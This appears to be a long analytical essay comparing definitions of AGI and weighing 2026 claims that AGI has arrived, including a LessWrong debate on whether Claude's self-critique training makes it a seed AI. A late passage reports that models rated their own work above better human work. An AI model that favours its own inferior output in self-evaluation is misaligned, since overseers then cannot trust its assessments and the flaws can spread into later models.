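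Hassabis has a better argument, which is about design. Einstein had a human brain, so the brain's architecture can produce general relativity, and a machine architecture that can't is less capable than ours. But this compares the best result from one design with the typical result from another. Nearly two billion people were alive in 1915, and one of them came up with the theory. If a single success makes the brain's architecture general, it seems unfair to fail a machine architecture because one trained system, or even a thousand, didn't manage it. His argument supports asking whether a *kind* of system can ever make such a discovery, but it doesn't show that every system must make one to count as AGI, any more than every person must make one to count as generally intelligent.

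Legg categorizes AGI differently from his co-founder Hassabis. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and ASI comes after that. Someone who uses these terms can agree both with Hassabis about what full AGI requires and with the LessWrong complaint about what ordinary people can do.

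### Breadth and excellence

Opponents of the demanding standard say that "general" describes the breadth of an ability, not its excellence. They count a person who is fairly bad at a thousand things as general, but not a chess program that can beat every human. Hassabis partly agrees. He told Kantrowitz that by "general" he means general learning, the ability to pick up new knowledge in any domain. Even a twelve-year-old who has made no scientific discoveries has that ability.

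But breadth is hard to separate completely from excellence, because some activities have no mediocre version. A person can play chess badly, but it makes little sense to speak of inventing general relativity badly. If the list of things humans do includes devising fundamental theories, a machine needs genius to cover the whole list, but it doesn't if the list includes only what most people do. Whether breadth requires genius therefore depends on whether rare achievements belong on the list, which is a decision about how to define AGI.

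The related objection, that almost nobody would count as generally intelligent under the demanding standard, is also about usage. A term for machines doesn't have to fit people, just as a definition of "racing car" doesn't have to fit most cars. But AI researchers borrowed "general intelligence" from descriptions of people, who were the only clear examples of it. A definition that excludes nearly all people conflicts with that original use, and should at least state that "human-level" doesn't mean the level of most humans.

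Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They question whether humans are general at all and argue that AGI, even in its most coherent form, is a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. In *agi (disambiguation)*, Sun quotes one of them, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, as saying that "Even human intelligence is very specialized." If they are right, the fact that no human meets a definition of AGI is no objection to it. But then there is also little reason to define generality by human ability, whether average or brilliant.

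### The Einstein test

Hassabis has said in more than one interview that an AGI should be able to invent. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he says that machines can play Go at the level of a world champion, and asks whether a machine could *invent* Go, or arrive at relativity with the information Einstein had. He also wants an AGI to perform consistently across all cognitive tasks, whereas existing systems are very strong at some and surprisingly weak at others.

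At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis said that his definition of AGI had never changed and proposed an "Einstein test" (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

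According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that Einstein was an extreme exception and that the test defines superintelligence rather than AGI. Musk is right that it measures something far beyond ordinary ability. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it, including several who later won Nobel Prizes. Failure would therefore be very weak evidence that a system lacked general intelligence. It might not even be good evidence that the system lacked scientific talent, since far less text survives from before 1911 than present models learn from, so the system might fail for lack of material.

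Success would be impressive if the training data contained nothing written after 1911. But it would show only that the system could do theoretical physics, not that it could write a good novel or plan a journey, let alone compose like Mozart. The test covers one item in Hassabis's definition, and a specialised physics machine might pass it.

### One genius or the best in every field

Hassabis wants a system that can reach such heights "across all these domains", which is a very different standard from matching Einstein. If there are a hundred fields, and even the most talented person needs ten years to reach the top of one, reaching the top of all of them would take a thousand years. Talent is also uneven, so most people who could lead one field couldn't lead another however long they lived.

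His answer to Kantrowitz therefore works for each achievement separately but not for the combination. Einstein shows that a human can produce general relativity, and Mozart shows that a human can write *The Magic Flute*, but neither shows that one person can do both, and nobody has. A machine that matched the leading person in every field would not surpass that person in any of them, so by Hassabis's definition it would not be superintelligent. But no person could compete with it overall. It could also combine ideas from fields whose leading experts had never spoken to each other. Musk and Kantrowitz have good reason to think that "superintelligence" is a better name for such a machine.

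The difference began to matter in practice in November 2026, when Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, says in Veja's *Dario Amodei defende moderar IA, mas sua turma quer “dominar o mundo”* that nothing humanity has achieved compares with the proof in intellectual power. Such comparisons are hard to make across subjects, but if a person had proved the hypothesis, everyone would agree that she was among the best mathematicians ever.

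The proof doesn't satisfy Hassabis's definition. Ten months earlier he had told Kantrowitz that AI's solutions to problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős were welcome but far from true invention, however many there were. The Riemann hypothesis is much harder, but Riemann posed it. NewsNowGR makes the same objection to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, quoting a comparison with finding a needle after somebody else has built the hay barn and pointed out where to look. The comparison is a little unfair to mathematicians, because a long proof usually requires somebody to invent new concepts and smaller conjectures along the way. Still, choosing which questions are worth asking is a separate skill, and Hassabis can reasonably require it.

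AI can now compete with the best human minds in parts of mathematics but still falls short of ordinary people elsewhere. When DeepMind's leaders launched a new institute in September 2026, they wrote that current systems fail at some basic tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that they expect those gaps to close soon and define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) describes the same pattern, with superhuman knowledge and language alongside fragile reasoning and visual understanding.

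This makes "minimal" a slightly misleading name. Legg would test for minimal AGI with a large set of typical human tasks. If a system passed them all, teams of people would then get full access to it and months to search for an ordinary task it couldn't do. Finding one would be enough to fail it. A machine might therefore make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and perhaps speed up AI research enormously, years before it qualified as a minimal AGI. The demanding standard is a later stage of the same progression only if it also includes everything that ordinary people can do, as Legg's full AGI does.

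### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the argument over the word "AGI". Sun reports that he finds the term too religious and too much like science fiction, and prefers "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeats the definition of powerful AI from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and says AI at this level raises concerns for civilisation as a whole.

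Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his description, it is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It can use text, sound, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, as a person working remotely does. It can work on a task by itself for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

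The most demanding part of Amodei's definition is not the one people usually quote, about the Nobel Prize winner, but the standard for remote work. Powerful AI does whatever a person can do through a computer, from ordering materials to directing experiments, with a skill "exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". Surpassing a Nobel laureate in most fields isn't especially hard on a literal reading, since a laureate in chemistry may be a poor programmer or novelist. Surpassing the most capable person at every kind of remote work is harder than anything Hassabis asks for in those areas, because he would accept AI that only matches the best people. Amodei sometimes puts it more strongly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him asking readers to imagine 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist".

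In other areas Amodei asks for less than Hassabis. His definition leaves out the athlete's physical abilities and covers only most relevant fields, so a machine that never created a new style of painting could be powerful AI without being an AGI in Hassabis's sense. Amodei also includes numbers and speed in the definition. A single copy of the same model, running slowly on one expensive machine, would be just as intelligent but would not be a "country of geniuses". This suits his purpose of naming a situation that governments should worry about, since the number of copies is much of what makes it worrying.

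Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that surpasses its own designers at designing AI, and neither definition identifies such a machine. Only a small part of what Hassabis and Amodei require is relevant to designing AI, and painting and sport are irrelevant. Good's argument therefore doesn't support a definition that requires excellence in everything.

### What people expect when they hear "AGI"

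Defenders of the human-competitive standard also appeal to the history of the term. For years, people have read that AGI might cure every disease or kill everyone. If somebody announces that a chatbot with average reasoning is an AGI, people will assume it is the machine they have read about. The LessWrong user who made this argument cared more about these associations than about the literal meaning of "general".

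The user who had complained replied that the famous warnings are about superintelligence rather than AGI. Bostrom's book is called *Superintelligence*, and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, also attributes human extinction to superintelligence. The definitions mostly support this reply. As Sun notes, Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" for AI that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and he expected the greatest risks to come later, from machines far beyond that. Goertzel wanted an AGI to solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones, with some understanding and control of itself, but he didn't require genius.

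Still, the associations are real. Many of the people who warned about AGI expected superintelligence to follow it quickly, so "AGI could kill everyone" was a natural shorthand for their two-step argument. The shorthand does little harm if superintelligence follows within months. If it takes decades, or if the first machines to qualify as AGI are too weak to bring it about, readers who learned only the shorthand will be badly misled. Whether the word's history supports the demanding standard therefore depends partly on how quickly AGI leads to superintelligence.

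AI can be dangerous before it matches the best human minds. Axios quotes Amodei as most worried about biology, because of its potential for destruction and the difficulty of defending against an attack. For someone who wanted to make a dangerous pathogen, an AI as good as a competent laboratory scientist, with endless patience, might be enough.

A more practical objection to the minimal standard is that machines keep passing low bars without any of the expected consequences. Sanghi and Dowe reported in 2003 that a program of about 960 lines had beaten the average human score on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common types of question, such as finding the missing number in a sequence, and could do nothing else. Sun predicts that a company will similarly declare that it has built AGI, people will argue about whether it counts, and little will change in the outside world. If that happened,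 people would learn very little from hearing a system called AGI.

But the IQ program matched ordinary people on only a handful of puzzles and was nowhere near them at anything else, so its score reflects a bad test rather than a low standard. Today's models are far more capable, and it is still doubtful that they meet the minimal standard. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* responds to *A Definition of AGI*, a paper that sets the standard at a well-educated adult. The post's writer describes asking a language model to make a change and then asking whether the change was a good idea. The model replied that it absolutely was not, which the writer compares to a hairdresser giving a customer exactly the haircut they asked for and then saying that it looks awful. In the writer's view, GPT-5 lacked something that most people have, although nobody could say precisely what.

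Legg also thinks AI hasn't reached the minimal standard. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says that in September 2026 he called announcements of AGI premature and was still comfortable with a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028. If he is right, the absence of dramatic consequences isn't evidence that the minimal standard is empty. But that absence does count against the label "baby AGI", which fits systems that have been around for years but would suggest something more momentous to many readers.

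Supporters of the minimal standard worry about the opposite mistake. If people keep saying "it's not AGI" until a machine overwhelms them, they will have had no warning from the term. A single high bar is like an exam that reports only whether a student has won the top prize. She could improve from 20 percent to 84 and be told "not yet" every time. A scale with five named levels would at least show her progress.

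This is a claim about how people react to words, and the LessWrong users offered no evidence for it beyond examples of confused commentary. A low bar could also make people complacent, because anyone who hears that AGI arrived in 2023 and did no great harm may pay less attention to the next announcement. And a high bar doesn't have to make AGI seem distant. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, and that by the following May he expected it in around 2030. In August 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview also published as Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, that it would take two to three years. His standard is one of the highest anyone has proposed, yet he now expects a machine to meet it around when Legg gives even odds for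 the minimal one. Legg put full AGI three to six years after that. The two men founded the same laboratory, and they would disagree about the facts here even if they used the same definition.

Amodei likewise combines a demanding definition with the view that powerful AI may be close. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, by which AI improves as developers use more computing power, hold for only another year or two.

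The remaining argument for the minimal standard is that the higher level already has a name. A machine that matches the best humans can be called a weak ASI, which leaves "AGI" free for something closer to ordinary ability. The user who proposed this thought weak and strong ASI belong together because either would be disastrous if its goals conflicted with ours. That factual judgement might be wrong. People could perhaps contain a few machines that equalled the best scientists, especially if those machines were expensive to run, but a machine that far surpassed everybody might be impossible to contain.

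It also conflicts with the way most writers use "superintelligence", to mean machines *far* beyond the best humans. A machine that only matched the best humans would be above "AGI" under the minimal standard but below "superintelligence" in the usual sense. "Superintelligence" is becoming vague too. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that many chief executives have suggested that AGI is already here, and that President Trump urges the people he deals with to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If they do, the word will cover chatbots as well.

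## Published AGI scales and the claims that AGI has arrived

In 2026 several prominent people announced that AGI had arrived. Such claims are easier to check against criteria written before the system appeared, and three published scales provide such criteria. The scales compare machines with different groups of people, so the same system can be an AGI on one scale and fall well short on another.

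### Google DeepMind's percentiles

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, grades a system by how well it performs and how many kinds of task it can do. A narrow system gets a grade for one task or a small group of tasks, while a general one has to reach the grade on most non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill.

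| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Imagen, an image generator |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go |
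| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

Every general system on this scale is some kind of AGI, so ChatGPT was rated "Emerging AGI" in 2023. "Competent AGI" is much harder to reach, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) listed it as not yet achieved. The scale can therefore support both the claim that AGI arrived years ago and the claim that it hasn't arrived.

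"Skilled adults" are the people who have the skill in question, so for a skill that few people learn, the 50th percentile of skilled adults is far above the ordinary person. For example, if 50 of a thousand adults can translate from Italian, a program that translates better than 25 of them is at the 50th percentile and is rated only Competent, although it translates better than 975 of the thousand.

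How a system gets its results does not affect its level on the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey that calls the fourth level "Exceptional" instead of "Virtuoso", explains that an AGI need not be conscious or sentient. It only has to be able to do a person's work, whether or not anyone has yet employed it. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability, on a scale that runs from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent, according to *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). A very able system could still be only a tool if people used it as one.

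Chess players have ratings, so it is easy to find the 90th percentile. Nobody has a comparable ranking of people who manage hospital wards or comfort a grieving friend, and for most tasks no one has measured the percentiles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes to give people and machines identical tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most of them would be unskilled at most specialised work, so a machine could beat their median and still be below the Competent level.

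### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025, requires an AGI to have the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its tests are based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists use to design IQ tests. The theory has a general factor at the top, a layer of broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

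*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how the broad abilities, 16 of them in one standard list, became a test for machines. Hendrycks and his colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell, touch and the sense of bodily movement, and built ten machine abilities from the rest: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system could meet this definition of AGI and still be very bad at sport, but Hassabis would not count such a system as AGI.

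Each ability is worth 10 percent of the total score, and a system that scores 100 percent counts as an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 did well on knowledge and mathematics but had almost no ability to store long-term memories.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores, since a person with an extreme deficiency in one ability usually has trouble functioning, however good the others are. It varies an exponent *p* that controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With ten abilities *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the general formula for such an average is

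score = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Take an invented system that has full marks on nine abilities and 10 percent on memory storage.

| Type of average | *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 91% |
| Geometric mean | approaching 0 | 79% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 53% |
| Lowest ability only | approaching −∞ | 10% |

The same machine therefore appears nearly finished or barely started depending on the choice of *p*, which no experiment can settle. The choice affects only how progress is measured, because a system needs full marks in all ten abilities to score 100 percent, whatever the value of *p*. This makes the definition stricter in one way than the DeepMind scale, which requires competence in "most" tasks, though an educated adult is an easier standard to meet than the median professional in every trade.

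*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) checks strong claims about AGI against several families of definition. It concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail this definition because of their uneven profile. It also finds that the definition doesn't require a system to act on its own, but leaves unclear whether good answers to an examiner's prompts are enough.

The published scores are now old. By August 2026 the definition's website listed no results for models released that year, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used figures from the original table. Any claim that the models of late 2026 pass or fail is therefore an extrapolation, especially about memory.

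### Aguirre's grades

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, grades general-purpose AI in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He calls the lowest grade "human-competitive", a term that in the dispute over the AGI standard meant able to compete with the best human minds.

| Aguirre's grade | Level of skill | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive, or "weak" AGI | A typical professional, on a broad range of tasks | OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 |
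| Expert-competitive, or "partial" AGI | A human expert, on most tasks, with limited autonomy | Possibly o3 with extra tools, in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences |
| Full AGI | A top expert or better, on roughly all intellectual tasks, without help | None |
| Superintelligence | Beyond the combined expertise of humanity | None |

The essay is slightly inconsistent about the lowest grade, "human-competitive". *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human that introduces the grades, puts it at the typical professional's level in its text and at "average human level" in its table. Those levels are far apart for any work that requires training. His examples suggest that he had a loose standard in mind, like the "smart but limited temp worker" to whom he compares the AI of the time.

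Aguirre's definition of full AGI is very demanding. He asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of, including chief executives, scientists and writers, combined into one person who speaks 100 languages and works for less than the minimum wage. He accepts that no human has this kind of intelligence, and says a large group of top experts would have it if somebody could combine them. This is close to what Hassabis means by AGI, except that Hassabis also includes athletes. Aguirre reserves the term "superintelligence" for systems that surpass such a group.

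### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's definition may be the most influential one that sets a single threshold instead of a scale. Financial Express' *NVIDIA boss Jensen Huang proclaims humans have already ‘achieved AGI’* quotes the company's charter, which defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition judges a machine by the jobs it could take over, as Gubrud's did in 1997, and it requires autonomy, which the DeepMind scale does not.

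The charter's definition leaves several things unclear. Much paid work is physical, so software that could do every office job might still fail if jobs like plumbing and nursing count. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. The work that counts as valuable also changes as machines improve. Once software can translate a manual for a few cents, translating manuals is no longer worth much, and a system that does it perfectly gets little credit under a test weighted by current wages. A company could therefore keep automating work that was valuable five years earlier and never pass the test.

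OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". According to leaked documents mentioned by Aguirre, its contract with Microsoft defined AGI by the $100 billion it would bring in for OpenAI. That threshold is easy to check, but a machine could meet it by being a popular companion or selling advertising very well.

### Is Claude already a seed AI?

Late in 2025 a LessWrong user argued that people had raised their standards so often that they had missed the arrival of AGI, weak superintelligence and seed AI. The user recalled that in 2010 an AGI would only have had to play chess and talk about the game, which language models could do by about 2021. The claim about seed AI is more interesting because it is about a process that people can examine.

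It rests on Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. The model answers a question, criticises its answer against a list of principles and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model compares pairs of answers, and its preferences become the training signal. Claude's judgements therefore help shape the next Claude. The user called this a seed AI, though perhaps a slow one.

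In reply, some people pointed out that a seed AI is supposed to improve without people, but Anthropic's staff choose the principles, curate the data and check that the new model is better. Others doubted that self-criticism was behind the gains. Language models were already improving quickly before 2022 because people made them larger and trained them better, so Claude's progress doesn't show that Claude caused it. One person wasn't sure that Claude's contribution was positive.

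Another reply disputed the word "recursive". It argued that a model that learns to notice its own mistakes gets better at answering questions but hasn't improved the method that taught it to notice them. The loop would be recursive if the model used its new skill to find a better training algorithm or design a faster chip. The user answered that this was a matter of degree, since any system that uses its outputs to improve its later outputs is recursive in form. The user also said that nearly every leading project would slow down without such loops.

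The user is right about the form, and Yudkowsky's distinction between an improver and its content doesn't entirely exclude Constitutional AI. A better model is a better critic, so part of the improver does improve. But part of the improver also improves in the supercompiler that speeds itself up by 20 percent and then by 3. The important question is whether the gains continue, which *k* measures in Yudkowsky's formula. Nobody has shown that a model criticising itself while people only watch has a *k* near 1, and the self-revising systems that Zhang and colleagues reviewed mostly levelled off. Constitutional AI was also meant to make Claude helpful and harmless, not good at designing AI.

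Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* links to a METR report that progress at Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. It is no longer reasonable to doubt, as some replies did, that Claude helps. But Claude helps by writing code and running experiments, which is not what the original argument was about. The objection about people is also still valid. Another participant in the thread said that one might call the whole of Anthropic a seed AI, including its models, hardware and staff, but not the model without the researchers. Vinding's argument about tools and people implies that, by that standard, the chip maker Intel has been a seed AI for decades.

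The thread's claim about weak superintelligence is easier to dismiss. The user reasoned that average human intelligence is normal, so anything above it is "super". By this rule, half of humanity would be superintelligent. Since at least the 1990s, "superintelligence" has consistently meant intelligence far beyond that of the best human minds.

### The claims of February 2026

*AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post by a programmer, appeared a little over two weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 on the same day. As best he could recall, in 2018 he would have expected an AGI to think, plan, achieve goals and be flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". He thought the new models clearly did the first three. They couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed the software and robots around them. He called the models "minimum viable AGI",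 just general enough to deserve the name, and conceded that they lacked the continual learning and full perception people usually associate with AGI.

The word "attempt" sets a range of tasks but almost no level of skill, so the post describes something like DeepMind's Emerging AGI, which had existed since 2023 by DeepMind's own count. The models would also fit Aguirre's lowest grade. They wouldn't pass the well-educated-adult test while they lacked long-term memory, and the post gives no reason to think they would match the median professional outside programming.

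Commenters made much the same complaint in practical terms. One thought the writer was too impressed because he used the models for coding, where they were strongest. Another noted that the models could do only about 12 human hours' worth of work on a task before they needed help. A third wanted a stricter rule, under which a system is narrow if anyone can name a computer task that a typical person can do and the system can't. That rule is clear, but it would let one odd failure outweigh everything else, and someone who searched long enough could probably find one in any system or person.

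The writer said he wasn't really offering a rigorous argument. He was frightened and hoped a plain statement would lead people to press their governments for more time for safety research. Another user feared the announcement would underwhelm people and make them less ready to believe the next one.

The other claim that month came from four academics, two of them philosophers and the others working in computer science and linguistics. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

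They argue by accumulating evidence, as people do when they judge one another, instead of relying on a single test. The University of California's account, by Johnson, describes three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, solutions to PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
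- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say the leading language models meet the first two. They don't require the third, because hardly any human meets it and nobody concludes that everyone else lacks general intelligence.

This is a good argument against Hassabis's standard, but a weaker one for the claim that the models meet the minimal standard. A teenager who wins gold at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also remember a new classmate's name, find the way home and notice that a plan has stopped working. Examiners don't test these abilities because they can assume human contestants have them. A machine may lack them, so its medal is evidence of much less. *A Definition of AGI* tests these abilities separately, and GPT-5 lost most of its points on them.

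One critic made the more philosophical objection that Chen and colleagues treat a person and a language model as black boxes and compare their outputs, even though human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which the concept of intelligence comes, while a language model is a product whose makers know its operating principles. This may be relevant to whether a model *understands* anything, but it doesn't identify a task that a person can do and the model can't. An employer, or a government worried about an intelligence explosion, would mostly want to know which tasks the model can do.

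### Huang's announcement and Marcus's reply

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, discussed AGI on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026. Fridman proposed that an AGI could start, grow and run a technology company worth a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He was thinking of an app or a digital influencer that became an instant success and might fade within months, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) noted that nobody could agree on the term's meaning.

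OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and three days later Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The rest of his post was about the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained the model. The Next Web (2026) noted that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had just called Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed AGI was here but left users to decide. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year.

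The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, responded within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also thought Astra fell short of the usual definitions. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he accepted that Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming, but saw no evidence of the same ability in general.

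Marcus is right that Huang gave no definition. Huang came close to giving one later that month, when an interviewer asked him whether AGI was here. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that he said yes and gave the example of a self-driving car. He said he needed the car only to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that it was already superintelligent at driving, with a tenth of the accidents. But this describes narrow AI, which the term "artificial general intelligence" is meant to exclude.

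Marcus's own standard also has a problem. He estimated that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he drew up with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. They made the list for a bet at odds of 10 to 1, before the definition existed, using criteria from two of Marcus's earlier essays. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as a way to make the definition's "well-educated adult" concrete, but says it includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults can do. Forrester objects that Marcus, who is one of Hendrycks's 32 co-authors, helped to write one definition and then judged Astra by a harder one. The objection is fair, though Astra might well fail the easier definition too, and nobody has published its score on it.

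Forrester, a research and consulting firm, later also announced that AGI had arrived. Unlike Huang, it had published its criteria, in August 2025. They require software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester says Astra is "just barely over the thresholds" for two of the three. It nevertheless counts Astra as "competent AGI", the first of four stages, which has to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system that needs a specific domain is hardly general, and one that needs close supervision is not "highly autonomous", as the charter requires.

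The best evidence for Astra was its result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a player has to work out by playing. Frontier models had scored about 1 percent on it earlier in the year. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, where it wrote its own software libraries while playing, and 99.9 percent with an OpenAI setup that helped it keep track of what it had learned. With the OpenAI setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels it completed. The test is quite similar to the board-game test that Ruthenis offered Christiano in 2023, although the games are simpler than chess. No intelligence explosion followed within weeks, but Ruthenis had stopped trusting the test long before Astra's result.

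ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, also denied that a perfect score would prove AGI. As Diario TI explains, the games are small, closed worlds with a definite goal, in which the same action always has the same result; most jobs don't have these features.

### Famous proofs and ordinary staff work

The contrast became extreme in November 2026. Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Shapira's links for that month include 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased OpenAI model and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote out in 13 million lines. AI is now above the 99th percentile of skilled adults at proving theorems, by any reasonable measure.

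That month the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

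Epoch is one small employer with able staff, and its tasks all come from AI research, so its test can't place a model at a percentile of skilled adults in general. Models might do better on an accounting firm's tasks. But the test still counts against the claim that the models have reached Competent AGI, let alone the charter's bar, because they fell short on every task even though skilled desk work of this kind is what language models do best.

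A likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof but can't tell whether a report has picked out the right findings. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of attempted proofs and reward the ones that succeed. Benchmarks also need clear answers, so they mostly measure the work that is easiest to train for, and models will tend to look better on benchmarks than on office work. Roytburg reports that the economist Basil Halperin had a similar experience with a smaller task. GPT-5.6 moved his old playlists from one music service to another, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

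Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters to whether Claude is a seed AI, because if a model learns by criticising its own work, a critic that favours its own inferior work will train the next model to produce more of it. People can correct this by curating the results, as they were doing according to replies on LessWrong.

### Is the word still useful?

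Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks these arguments are a sign that the term "AGI" is no longer useful. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single thing from far away. In the early 2000s, the term usefully distinguished that distant goal from things like spam filters. AI is now inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. If its abilities had all risen together from a preschool child's level to a PhD graduate's, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are so uneven, a long time could pass between meeting one definition and meeting another. Two people discussing AGI may not notice that one means OpenAI's o3 with a few tools and the other means a system that could run civilisation alone.

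Toner suggests that people name the change they expect and the milestone that would cause it. For example, fully automated AI research could start an intelligence explosion, AI as adaptable as people could cause lasting mass unemployment, and AI that no longer needed humans for energy or chips could do without them. She accepts "superintelligence" as a term for the general idea that AI still has far to go, because she thinks it remains distant enough to be a useful reference point.

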